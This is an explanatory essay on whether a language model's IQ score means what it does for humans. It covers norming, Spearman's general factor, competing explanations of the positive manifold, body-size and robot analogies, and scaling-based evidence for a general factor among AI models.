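# Can an AI system's IQ score be compared with a human's? The general factor of intelligence and the limits of human tests

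## What an IQ score says about a person, and what g is

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tests with that of other people of about the same age. Psychologists wrote the tests for humans, and schools, armies and clinics have used them for more than a century. More recently, people have begun giving them to large language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce text. Typically, someone types the questions into a chatbot, counts the correct answers, converts the total to an IQ score using the table that came with the test, and publishes the result, such as 120.

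A person with an IQ of 120 scored higher than about 91 percent of people, and people with such scores tend to do well at school and at work. Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to a chatbot with the same score. Some hold that the number means nothing outside the human population. Others think that AI systems have a general ability of their own, which would make their scores informative. A third group would stop using human-based scores for machines and measure them in some other way. To judge between these views, one has to know what an IQ score is for humans and why it is informative about them.

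### From a raw score to an IQ

The raw score on a test is the number of correct answers. It says little by itself, since it depends on how hard the questions are. The publisher therefore first gives the test to a norming sample, a large group of people who are meant to represent the population, and works out their mean score and their standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread around the mean). A formula then turns every later raw score into an IQ:

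IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − human mean) / human standard deviation

Suppose the norming sample averaged 30 correct answers with a standard deviation of 6. Someone who gets 38 right is 8/6, or 1.33, standard deviations above the mean, so their IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.33 = 120. The 100 and the 15 are conventions, but the mean and standard deviation depend on who was in the sample. If the sample had averaged 34 with the same standard deviation, 38 correct answers would give an IQ of 110. Publishers usually keep separate norms for each age group. A chatbot has no age in the relevant sense, so whoever scores it has to choose which age group's norms to use.

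The emphasis on comparison goes back to the first tests. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed them with Théodore Simon, had the task of finding children in Paris schools who needed special classes. As Akbay recounts in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, a critical history of the field, Binet started without a satisfactory definition of intelligence, and he and Simon built a tool for ranking and classifying children. Early IQs were true quotients, calculated by dividing a child's "mental age" by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. Modern tests still compare people but no longer use this calculation.

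An IQ is thus a rank among people, not an amount of anything. The scale has no zero point, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of something as a person with 70. If everybody became much better at the test and the publisher drew up new norms, the average would still be 100. Scores near the top also rest on little data. On a bell curve only about one person in 30,000 reaches 160, so a norming sample of 2,000 people would most likely include nobody at that level, and a score there depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A test also cannot measure ability beyond its hardest questions. If the test in the example has 48 questions, a perfect paper gives 145, even for a machine that could have answered far harder ones.

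### The positive manifold and Spearman's inference

Most IQ tests consist of several subtests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, memory for digits and patterns with a missing piece, and the IQ comes from the total. In people, scores on different mental tests correlate positively, so those who do better than average on one tend to do better than average on the rest. Without this correlation, adding up the subtests would make little sense. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold, and van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, describe it as robust across kinds of task and across populations.

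The statistician Shalizi (2007) argues in *g, a Statistical Myth* that test makers produce the positive correlations among tests themselves, by keeping only tests that agree with existing ones. A partisan reply, the blog essay *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, collects batteries whose makers had no interest in such agreement or hoped to avoid it. For example, the makers of the 1989 revision of the Woodcock-Johnson test meant to measure nine separate abilities, but the correlations among its 29 subtests are all positive, ranging from 0.046 to 0.728. In another case, the same people took three batteries with 42 tests between them, and all 861 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. The reply seems right on this narrow point, since the makers of three batteries based on different theories could hardly have arranged for their tests to correlate with one another's.

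The English psychologist Charles Spearman drew the inference from which the field grew. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904) he reported how pupils at a preparatory school stood in four subjects, in musical talent, and in pitch discrimination, the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. The correlations were these:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
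|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Spearman was struck that the correlations were all positive and that they fell in a nearly constant order. Classics correlates more highly than English does with every other activity, and by a similar proportion: 1.24 times as high with French, 1.22 times with pitch and 1.24 times with music, though only 1.09 times with mathematics. This is roughly what we would expect if all six activities depended on a single thing, each to its own fixed degree. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether it was one thing or several, and chose not to discuss its inner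 nature in the paper.

### The one-factor model

Written as a formula, the idea is that

score on test j = loading j × g + a part specific to test j

Here g is the general factor in the human population, a single variable on which people differ. A test's loading measures how strongly the test is related to g. All scores, and g itself, are scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the specific parts of the scores correlate neither with g nor with each other. Two tests then have only g in common, so the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

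Suppose a vocabulary test correlates 0.56 with a pattern reasoning test and 0.48 with a digit memory test, and the reasoning and memory tests correlate 0.42 with each other. Multiplying vocabulary's two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the other two loadings and leaves the square of vocabulary's loading: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8, reasoning's is 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and memory's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

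The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores (the standard deviation squared) that the factor accounts for. The squares here are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.497, so a single factor accounts for about half of the variance in three quite different tests. The plain sum of the three scores correlates about 0.86 with the factor. An IQ is in effect such a sum, usually over more tests, which is why psychologists treat it as an estimate of g. In actual batteries, the factor's share of the variance is often lower. Serpico and Frixione (2018) put it at about 40 percent in *Can the g Factor Play a Role in Artificial General Intelligence Research?*, and Shalizi puts it at typically around a third.

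With three tests, the model can hardly fail, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. With four tests, there are six correlations for four loadings, so the model can fail to fit the data. It did fail on larger and more varied batteries. Two verbal tests, for instance, still correlate after the effect of g is removed, because they have more in common than g.

Psychologists responded with models in several layers. The most widely used is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. It puts many narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones above them (such as reasoning with new material, acquired knowledge, visual processing and processing speed) and, in most versions, g at the top. In his own analysis of the Woodcock-Johnson data, John Carroll fitted g and nine narrower factors. g accounted for 59 percent of the variance that the tests had in common,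 and the tests' loadings on g ranged from 0.28 to 0.78. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to The Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, describe such models as revisions that kept Spearman's basic idea in place for almost a century.

### g is a fact about differences between people

Every number in the worked example came from correlations, and calculating a correlation requires scores from many people who differ from one another. If only one person takes the three tests, her three scores aren't enough to calculate how the tests correlate. Researchers can still estimate where she stands on g, but only by using means, standard deviations and loadings calculated from other people's scores.

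Borsboom and colleagues (2009), in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, make the same point with a similar statistic. Suppose that genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variation in human height. This does not mean that genes account for 1.60 metres of a two-metre man's height. If an epidemic killed everyone else, his height would stay the same, but the 80 percent figure would no longer apply because there would be no variation to explain. Borsboom and colleagues extend the argument to correlations between people in general, so it also applies to g. The last person on earth could still solve the puzzles in an IQ test, but she would have no g, and she would have an IQ only relative to earlier people's recorded scores.

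Relations between people need not match relations within a person. In another hypothetical example from Borsboom and colleagues, coffee makes each individual more neurotic, even though the people who drink the most coffee tend to be the least neurotic. General factors also aren't specific to mental abilities. Shalizi ran a closely related analysis on ten attributes of car models and found a leading factor that correlated positively with price, weight, engine size and every other attribute except fuel economy. This factor amounts to the size of the car. It summarizes well how the models differ, but it isn't a component of any car.

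The chatbot's score of 120 therefore places it relative to people, on a scale based on differences between people. Finding out whether AI systems have a general factor of their own requires testing many of them and looking at how they differ from one another.

### Two meanings of "general intelligence"

The phrase "general intelligence" can be confusing here because it has two meanings. In AI research it usually means breadth. Serpico and Frixione write that researchers who aim at artificial general intelligence understand it as the ability to solve a variety of problems in different contexts, which humans have and a chess program lacks. A single system can have this ability, whereas psychometric g, on their account, is an abstract property of a population.

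Broad ability and a general factor can each exist without the other. Suppose there were a thousand identical copies of a system that can do everything a human professional can do. Each copy would have very broad abilities, but their scores would not differ, so there would be no correlations between tests and no general factor. If, instead, a group of creatures could manage only three simple tasks, and those that were good at one were good at the others, their scores would show a strong general factor even though their abilities were very narrow.

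Psychologists have also mixed up the two senses. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that g is a mechanism that all humans share and that evolved to deal with new kinds of problem. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, objected that the evidence for g concerns a source of differences between individuals, not a mechanism typical of the whole species. Others separate the two less sharply. *General Intelligence and Evolutionary Adaptation* (2017) lists several "realist" accounts, on which the abilities that go with g correspond to physical functions of the brain. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) take a middle position that seems right. They hold that a dimension of variation in a population is not the same as a process inside a person and does not require one, but that studies of how people differ can supply evidence about such processes.

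### Why the correlations are positive

The evidence supports different conclusions depending on why the positive manifold exists, and there are three main explanations. They are theories about people, so we can only infer what they imply for a mind built differently.

**One common cause.** The oldest explanation takes the one-factor model literally and holds that people differ in the amount of a single thing that every mental task draws on. Spearman spoke of mental energy; later candidates include speed of processing, working memory (the capacity to hold and handle information for a short time), brain size and the efficiency of neurons. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares tests on this view to a set of mediocre thermometers, whose readings agree as they are carried from place to place because temperature drives all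 of them. The main objection is that a century of research has produced no agreement on what the common cause is. If it is a feature of human biology, such as the speed of nerve signals, a computer has none of it, and the computer's test score cannot measure it. If it is something that any problem solver must have to some degree, a machine would have some too, and we would expect machines that do well on one test to tend to do well on others, much as people do.

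Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed in the 1910s that test scores can correlate without a common cause. Suppose that the mind contains many independent processes and that each test samples a large number of them. If two tests each use 100 equally important processes and share 56 of them, their scores will correlate 0.56. Shalizi simulated this with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 unrelated abilities. A single factor described 48 percent of the variance in the scores and passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. (Over a thousand new runs, the average share was 29 percent.) Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, both defenders of g, objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings, that closely related tests such as repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, and that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability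 where sampling would suggest a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that the facts behind these objections are all secure. Shalizi considers the model too successful, because real IQ batteries fail the one-factor check that his artificial data passed. If something like this model is true, the loadings reflect which processes the tests share in people. Machines that solve the same questions by other means would have different overlaps. Their scores could still correlate positively, but the resulting factor would be a different mixture, and a subtest that predicts the others well in people might predict them poorly in machines.

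**Abilities that reinforce one another.** The third explanation, mutualism, looks to development. Vocabulary helps a child to reason, reasoning helps the child to work out new words, and better memory permits better strategies, which make memory more efficient. Van der Maas and colleagues borrowed their equations from ecology, where a lake with clean water may also have more fish and more plants because each supports the others, without any "lake quality" behind them all. In the model, each ability xᵢ grows at a rate aᵢ towards a limit Kᵢ of its own, and other abilities push it further with strengths Mᵢⱼ:

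dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Each ability stops growing when it reaches its own limit plus what the others contribute, xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If two abilities have limits that are uncorrelated and vary equally across people, and each supports the other with strength 0.3, the adult abilities correlate 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55, even though they had no common factor at the start.

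A mutualism model in which all the links are equally strong implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so distinguishing the two takes data that follow people over time, not a single round of testing. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, those who reasoned better gained more in vocabulary, and mutualism accounted for the changes better than the g model did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children between six and eight. This is good evidence that at least these two abilities support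 each other as they grow. It does not rule out a common cause or overlapping processes as well, and van der Maas and colleagues allow that all three may play a part.

On the mutualist view, what we should expect of another kind of mind depends on how it acquired its abilities. A language model also acquires its skills over time, during training. If progress in one skill speeds up progress in others, models with more or better training should do better on many tests at once. But there is no reason for the links between skills to have the same strengths as in a growing child, and some could be negative, as when practice at one skill uses up capacity that another needs. A general factor might well appear among language models, with a different history and a different pattern of loadings from the human one.

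## The view that the score does not carry over: body size and purpose-built robots

A tailor takes many measurements of a person, such as chest, arm and inside leg, and in people these all correlate positively. An unsigned psychology article on the wiki host Fandom uses this example to explain g, the general factor of intelligence. According to the article, the sum of the measurements describes how big someone is better than any one of them does, and the total over a set of mental tests describes mental ability in the same way. Applying this reasoning to a robot's measurements is the simplest way to see why an IQ score might mean little for a machine.

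### From arms to legs

People with long arms usually have long legs because the same body plan and growth process produce both. *On the Relationship between Stature and the Length of the Appendages*, which covers children and adults of both sexes, calls the correlation between height and limb length "fairly high".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that adults' arms average 75 cm with a standard deviation of 4 cm, that their legs average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and that the two correlate 0.8. The best guess about someone's legs is then

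expected leg length = 0.8 × arm length

where both lengths are in standard deviations from the human mean. A woman with 83 cm arms is 2 standard deviations above the mean, so her legs should be about 1.6 above it, or 98 cm. The guess is not exact. People with arms like hers still vary in leg length, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) × 5 = 3 cm, so about 95 percent of them have legs between 92 and 104 cm. A tailor who had lost her leg measurement could still cut a passable pair of trousers.

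A welding robot in a car factory is bolted to the floor and has no legs. Its arm is 115 cm long, which is 10 standard deviations above the human mean, so the formula predicts a leg length 8 standard deviations above the human mean, or 130 cm, with a 95 percent range of 124 to 136 cm.

The measurement of the arm was correct. The mistake was applying the 0.8, which summarises how people differ, to a welding robot. It would be a mistake for an arm of any length. If the robot's arm were 75 cm long, the human average, the formula would predict legs of average human length, even though the robot has no legs. The same doubt therefore applies whether a chatbot has an IQ of 100 or 160.

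The same reasoning applies to IQ. Because of the positive manifold, a psychologist who has seen only a person's score can make a reasonable guess about abilities the test left out. Machines came about differently from human minds, so we can't assume that their abilities are correlated in the same way. Without those correlations, a machine's score shows only how well it did on the questions in the test. An electronic dictionary would get full marks for vocabulary, which in a person would suggest good reasoning as well, but the dictionary cannot reason at all.

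The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They write that skill at IQ-test puzzles correlates, at best, with one type of cognitive capacity "in one species". They also draw on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that intellectual skills correlate poorly even within humans. His view is hard to reconcile with the evidence for the positive manifold, but their conclusion does not depend on it, since one can accept that the correlations are strong in humans and still see no reason to expect them in a machine.

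### Physical fitness has a general factor too

Athletic performance is a closer comparison than arm length because it reflects ability. The AI researcher François Chollet makes this comparison in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), borrowing from the intelligence researcher James Flynn. A test of physical fitness might have people run 100 metres and a marathon, swim, do sit-ups and throw basketballs. Chollet expects all the results to correlate and a "physical g factor" to appear.

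He offered this as intuition. The blogger dynomight (2021), in *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, looked for data and found three usable studies, which covered 283 male and 336 female college students in Michigan, 105 students at two girls' schools in Sydney, and 330 Malaysian pupils aged 12 to 15. Among the Michigan men, most of the tests correlated positively with each other and none correlated negatively. The women's results were similar, with lower correlations for upper-body strength. Men with a stronger grip tended to be faster over 75 yards, although the extra weight of muscle could have slowed them down.

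Dynomight compared these with four batteries of mental tests, the largest of them taken by 12,813 members of the American armed forces. In both the physical and the mental tests, almost everything correlated positively, and similar tests (chin-ups and pull-ups, or two tests of mathematics) correlated most. The mental correlations were somewhat higher overall, but dynomight advises against making much of this, because more varied groups of people took the mental tests. Adding 80-year-olds to a group of 20-year-olds, for example, would sharply raise the correlations between physical tests, because the older people would do worse at everything.

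Chollet uses the comparison with physical fitness to ask how general such a factor is. Even a very fit person cannot survive on the surface of Venus or live in the sea. Human bodies evolved for the savannah and can also climb Mount Everest and play basketball, but all this is a tiny part of what a body might have to do. He thinks that human minds are specialised in the same way. People are nearly perfect at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. IQ tests do not reveal such limits because their makers include only tasks that people can do. On this account, g is general across human tasks, but this does not imply that it extends to other kinds of tasks or test-takers.

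Someone who runs 100 metres fast is probably also good at climbing stairs, since both depend on strong legs and a good heart. The same inference can fail for a machine, since a car covers the distance faster than any sprinter but cannot climb a step.

### Machines built for one task

The history of AI has real counterparts to the welding robot. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell reported that psychologists had found reasoning and search, planning, and several kinds of learning in human chess play. According to Chollet, researchers assumed that a program would need these general abilities to play well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without them, and neither the program nor what its makers had learned was much use beyond similar board games. Chollet applies the same lesson to IQ tests. If an engineer works out how to solve one type of IQ question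 and writes the solution as a program, the program will answer such questions correctly, but the only intelligence involved is the engineer's.

Machines that learn can be just as narrow. OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

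The blog post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq*, a reply to the essayist Scott Alexander's defence of intelligence as one broad faculty, makes a similar case with an imaginary "football quotient", the sum of a person's scores on dribbling, shooting and the other skills of football. Two players with the same total might have quite different strengths, but the total would still be a good summary and would probably help predict how well people play basketball. The post then adds a written half, on the rules. The post's guess is that the two halves would correlate moderately among American adults, because people who play tend to know the rules. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, might beat 99 percent of people on the written half but could not take the physical half. A trained monkey might do passably on the field but would fail the written half.

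According to the post, GPT-4 lacked more than a body. It might pass the bar exam, but without long-term memory it could not represent a client over several meetings. Voyager, a program that used a language model to play the building game Minecraft, mined diamonds but could not build a house because it saw so poorly. Nearly all humans have sight, long-term memory, language, motor control and the ability to pursue goals, whereas an AI system can lack any of these. The post attributes a large part of why g exists to this shared human architecture.

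The examples are dated because developers have given later models vision, memory and tools. These additions leave fewer components that could be missing entirely, but they don't make the correlations found in humans apply to AI systems. One response to the post also questions whether a shared list of components explains g. All regions of a person's brain use much the same neuron design, which varies slightly between people, so a better design would help with everything at once. Computing power might do the same for AI systems. If so, machines could lack much of the human architecture and still have a general factor.

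### The order in which abilities arrive

Sceptics also reject the common idea that AI is climbing a single scale, past the level of a dog and then of a child towards that of an adult. Some people who hold this idea expect to recognise dangerous AI by its level, early enough for governments to act. The sceptics argue that AI has gained abilities in an order nobody would have predicted from people. Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation. Later, language models wrote fluent essays and rhyming verse when they could not reliably count the letter i in "inconspicuous". New abilities repeatedly surprised the researchers building the models. If a general factor existed, the sceptics say, researchers could have predicted which ability would come next.

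This is more than a general factor requires, which is only that models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. Imagine five models that score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on counting letters and 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 on writing verse. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, although every model is far better at verse. A task's difficulty is separate from how strongly it correlates with other tasks, and only difficulty determines which ability appears earlier. Defenders of the idea add that if a general factor existed, one would expect several new abilities to appear together while researchers were working on something else.

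They also point out that a strong general factor would make early warnings rarer. Suppose half of all models have dangerous skill A and half have dangerous skill B. Either skill alone would alert people, but both together would be disastrous. If the skills are independent, half of all models have exactly one of them. If their correlation is 0.8, only 10 percent have exactly one, and 45 percent have both. Anyone who believes in a strong factor therefore has less reason to count on a warning, unless one skill is much easier than the other and so appears first.

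The replies are right about what a general factor requires, though they do not establish that there is one. The sceptics' examples are better evidence that a score on a human test would be a poor guide to which particular things an AI system could do, even if AI systems turned out to have a strong general factor. When a person has an IQ of 120, we assume without testing that she can count the letters in a word, because people who can answer the hard questions can nearly always do what people find easy. This did not hold for the machines that wrote verse and miscounted letters.

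### Different design, or design for a single task?

Unlike a person, the welding robot was built, and it was built to do one thing. These two differences have separate consequences. Most AI systems that people now give IQ tests to were also built, but not for a single task.

A company might sell a humanoid robot in three sizes, with arms of 50, 75 and 100 cm and legs of 60, 90 and 120 cm. Although the robots have no genes and never grew, arm length would predict leg length perfectly among them because the designers kept the proportions fixed. A correlation found in humans can therefore still hold in an unfamiliar design, but finding out whether it does requires measuring the robots rather than relying on human data.

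The answer also depends on which robots they measure. If we add three legless factory arms of 150, 200 and 250 cm, the correlation between arm and leg length across the six machines is −0.76. Long arms now go with short legs, although the three humanoids have not changed. This is a more severe form of the problem with the 80-year-olds, since human samples at least consist of one species.

Because robots are designed differently from humans, we can't assume that one with arms also has legs. If a robot was built for a single task, that assumption is also likely to be wrong. For example, if we know that its makers wanted it only to weld, we have reason to expect that it has no legs.

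Unlike the welding robot, large language models are built for breadth. Their developers train them on text about almost everything, and people use the same model to translate, calculate, write programs and give advice. Only the weaker consequence therefore applies to them. Their abilities may well be correlated, but the correlations found in humans are no evidence of this. Researchers have begun to check with factor studies of AI models.

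Even a general-purpose system can be improved in narrow ways. The maker of the humanoids could fit one with longer arms for a particular customer, and its arm length would then be a poor guide to its leg length. Chollet notes that more training data can raise a system's skill at one task without making it better at adapting to others. Coaching can have the same effect on people. A reader commenting on dynomight's article observes that practice raises a score on the practised test without transferring to other tasks. A careful psychologist would discount the score of someone who had spent months on past papers.

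In one respect, the comparison with bodies makes the argument look stronger than it is. A machine can have arms without legs or legs without arms, but mental tests overlap in what they measure. The study of stature and limbs notes that leg length is bound to correlate with height, since the legs are one of the main components of height. Written tests of arithmetic, logic and general knowledge also share a component, because anyone who takes them has to understand the questions. For this reason, some of the human correlation between such tests probably carries over to language models. But it carries over only to other tests with the same component, so a model's good score would be a reason to expect it to do fairly well on other written questions, and no reason to expect it to drive a car or remember a client.

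Another objection is that there may be no fact about a machine's overall ability for a score to estimate. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of the assumptions behind artificial general intelligence, argues that researchers who apply g to AI also carry over human judgements about which abilities count. Similarly, somebody has to decide which measurements go into "size", and tailors chose theirs to fit people. The objection is fair but easy to take too far, as Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues showed in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017), an April Fools' paper that claims to prove no machine will ever be larger than a human. They argue that "human-level largeness" is meaningless because it could refer to height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth times height squared, though they concede that lamp posts already exceed us in narrow dimensions. Yet a cargo ship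 is bigger than a person on every reasonable measure, so nobody has to settle the definition of size to compare them. The choice of measurements matters when a machine is ahead on some and behind on others, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel think is how AI systems are and will probably remain.

### Missing evidence is not missing ability

If the argument is sound, a high score does not support the conclusion that a machine has high general ability, though the machine may still have it. Similarly, someone who knows only that a robot has a 115 cm arm cannot tell whether it has legs, since it might be a purpose-built machine or a very large humanoid. A chatbot with an IQ score of 120 may be good at many things or at little besides test questions.

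Chilson and Schwitzgebel also caution against treating a system's failures as proof that it has no real intelligence. Critics often draw this conclusion from mistakes that no person would make, such as an image classifier taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Like the inference from a high IQ score, this conclusion assumes that abilities go together in machines as they do in people. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from these that humans lack general intelligence.

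The remaining option is to test the abilities one cares about directly, which is the better method even with people. dynomight gives the example of an employer filling a job that involves several mental tasks. The employer could guess from an applicant's g how well they would do at each task, but would have to test each skill to know. With a machine, the employer has no basis even for a guess until someone has shown that those abilities correlate in machines of that kind.

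## The view that AI systems have a general ability of their own

Many people who follow AI think language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. If so, an employer can make a reasonable guess about a model's untested skills from its score. The score would be informative for much the same reason a person's is, although the correlations would be between machines' scores and might have a different cause.

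### A summary, like strength

Scott Alexander's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) argues that the word "intelligence" works like the word "strength". To the charge that predictions about very intelligent machines treat intelligence as a mysterious essence, Alexander replies that they need no essence, because concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". When he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and gripping. People who are better at one of these are usually better at the rest, so one word can cover them all. If arm strength were unrelated to grip strength, and neither helped in a fight, the word would be useless.

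Exceptions to a general ability rule out some comparisons, but not all of them. If Tyson won at boxing and Arnold Schwarzenegger at lifting, there would be no objective answer to which of them is stronger, but both would be stronger than a grandmother. Likewise, Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, even if nobody can settle whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven.

Alexander supports the comparison with two correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematics sections of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, and the grip strengths of people's left and right hands correlate at 0.76. With a correlation of 0.72, there can still be brilliant writers who can't do mathematics. But if the scores follow bell curves, about 49 in 50 people who score two standard deviations above average in mathematics will also score above average in the verbal section.

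He then extends the claim beyond people. Humans do better on both sections than chimps, cows or fish, and GPT-4 does better on both than GPT-3 and GPT-2. The animals are weak evidence because a cow cannot take the SAT, and adding test-takers who score zero on everything will raise the correlation in almost any sample, as the 80-year-olds did with physical fitness. The GPT models are better evidence because all of them can at least attempt the questions.

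### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computing power eventually far outperform methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge of a problem. His main reason was that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving.

Alexander writes that many researchers in the 2000s and 2010s thought talk of "intelligence" was an excuse to avoid hard work, like believing that a car consists of horsepower and needs no pistons. OpenAI ignored them, trained a very large network on a lot of text, and got a system that uses language almost perfectly. Alexander also quotes Frederick Jelinek, a pioneer of language processing, who joked that his speech recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist.

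This does not explain why many abilities should improve together. More computing power also helped chess programs, which got better only at chess. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, attributes the difference to what language models learn to do. Developers train them to predict the next word of a text, and the predictions improve smoothly as the network, the amount of text and the computing power grow in the right proportions. Internet text records people arguing, calculating and recalling facts, so a model that gets better at predicting it also gets better at imitating all of these activities. Engineers first proposed the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, for translation alone. When other researchers trained larger Transformers on internet text, the models seemed to improve at translating, summarising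 and drawing inferences at the same time.

How much the bitter lesson supports depends on how it is read. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates a "hard" reading, that scale is enough, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on computation have historically beaten methods relying on human knowledge. Rogers also asks whose knowledge is in question, which is a fair question because these systems learn from what people have written. Alexander's argument does not depend on the hard reading, since he lists training data and clever network design alongside the network's size.

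### Scale as a common cause

Suppose that language models differ mainly in size, amount of training text, and quality of training. Each of these affects nearly everything a model does, so together they would make scores on different tasks correlate positively (a positive manifold), even if the tasks had nothing else in common.

Here are invented scores for five models on three tasks. The second column gives each model's training compute, the amount of computation used to train it, as a multiple of model A's. The numbers in brackets show how far each score is above or below the score predicted from training compute alone.

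| Model | Training compute | Arithmetic | Translation | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 34 (+4) | 17 (−3) | 37 (+1) |
| B | 10 | 38 (−2) | 36 (+6) | 44 (−4) |
| C | 100 | 46 (−4) | 40 (0) | 66 (+6) |
| D | 1,000 | 58 (−2) | 44 (−6) | 68 (−4) |
| E | 10,000 | 74 (+4) | 63 (+3) | 85 (+1) |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds, on average, 10 points in arithmetic, 10 in translation and 12 in programming. Arithmetic correlates 0.93 with translation and 0.95 with programming, and translation correlates 0.94 with programming. These correlations make a single score useful for prediction. Someone who knew the other four models' results and only model D's arithmetic score, 58, would predict a programming score of about 69. Its actual score is 68.

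All of this comes from differences in computing power. The bracketed numbers for one task do not correlate at all with those for another. If the five developers had used equal amounts of computing power, only the bracketed differences would remain, and a model's arithmetic score would not help predict its programming score. Real comparisons have a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations. A customer choosing among this year's models may therefore learn less from one score than they would expect from the correlations.

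Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, looked for the effect of scale in 77 real models from 21 families. A family here is a set of related models of different sizes. They estimated training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. From eight benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems, they then calculated the one weighted total on which the models differed most. Within a family, this total rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

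general capability ≈ efficiency of the family × log(compute) + a constant for the family

The line accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation within model families. The efficiency term allows for differences in data and training, which can let one developer get more capability than another from the same computing power.

Size alone explains less when the sample includes models from many developers. In Kearns's sample of 4,395 models and 19 tasks, the number of parameters accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the task. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after he removed the part of each score that size predicted. The remaining correlation could come from the amount of training text or the quality of training, which parameter count doesn't measure, or from something else the models share.

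The humanoid robots that came in three sizes had a size factor for the same reason. Such a factor weakens when the maker alters some of the robots for particular jobs, and the general factor in language models may have weakened in a similar way. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one factor explained 92 percent of the variance in four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers relied mostly on scaling. It explained 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, after some developers had begun to specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The drop is only weak evidence of a change, because the earlier group had just eight models and the later one had four.

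### Computing power as the counterpart of g

The critic who invented the football quotient agreed with Alexander that "intelligence" is a useful word for the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but thought it makes no sense to ask whether GPT-3 is smarter than a self-driving car, because their designs are too different. One reader replied that AI systems have no general factor apart from the raw amount of computation, but that this is a huge exception. The reader suggested that computing power and the efficiency of the software that runs the networks may play the same role in AI systems that g plays in people.

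The same reader traced g to the design of people's neurons rather than to a shared list of components, citing as evidence that g correlates even with reaction speed and shooting accuracy. Correlations between such different skills would be surprising if each region of the brain had its own kind of neuron.

This is a plausible guess about people, but the evidence also fits other explanations. Alexander himself mentions health, nutrition and exposure to lead, any of which could affect both reactions and reasoning. He puts the correlation between brain size and intelligence at about 0.2, so brain size accounts for only about 4 percent of the variance in intelligence. By that comparison, size matters much more among language models than among people.

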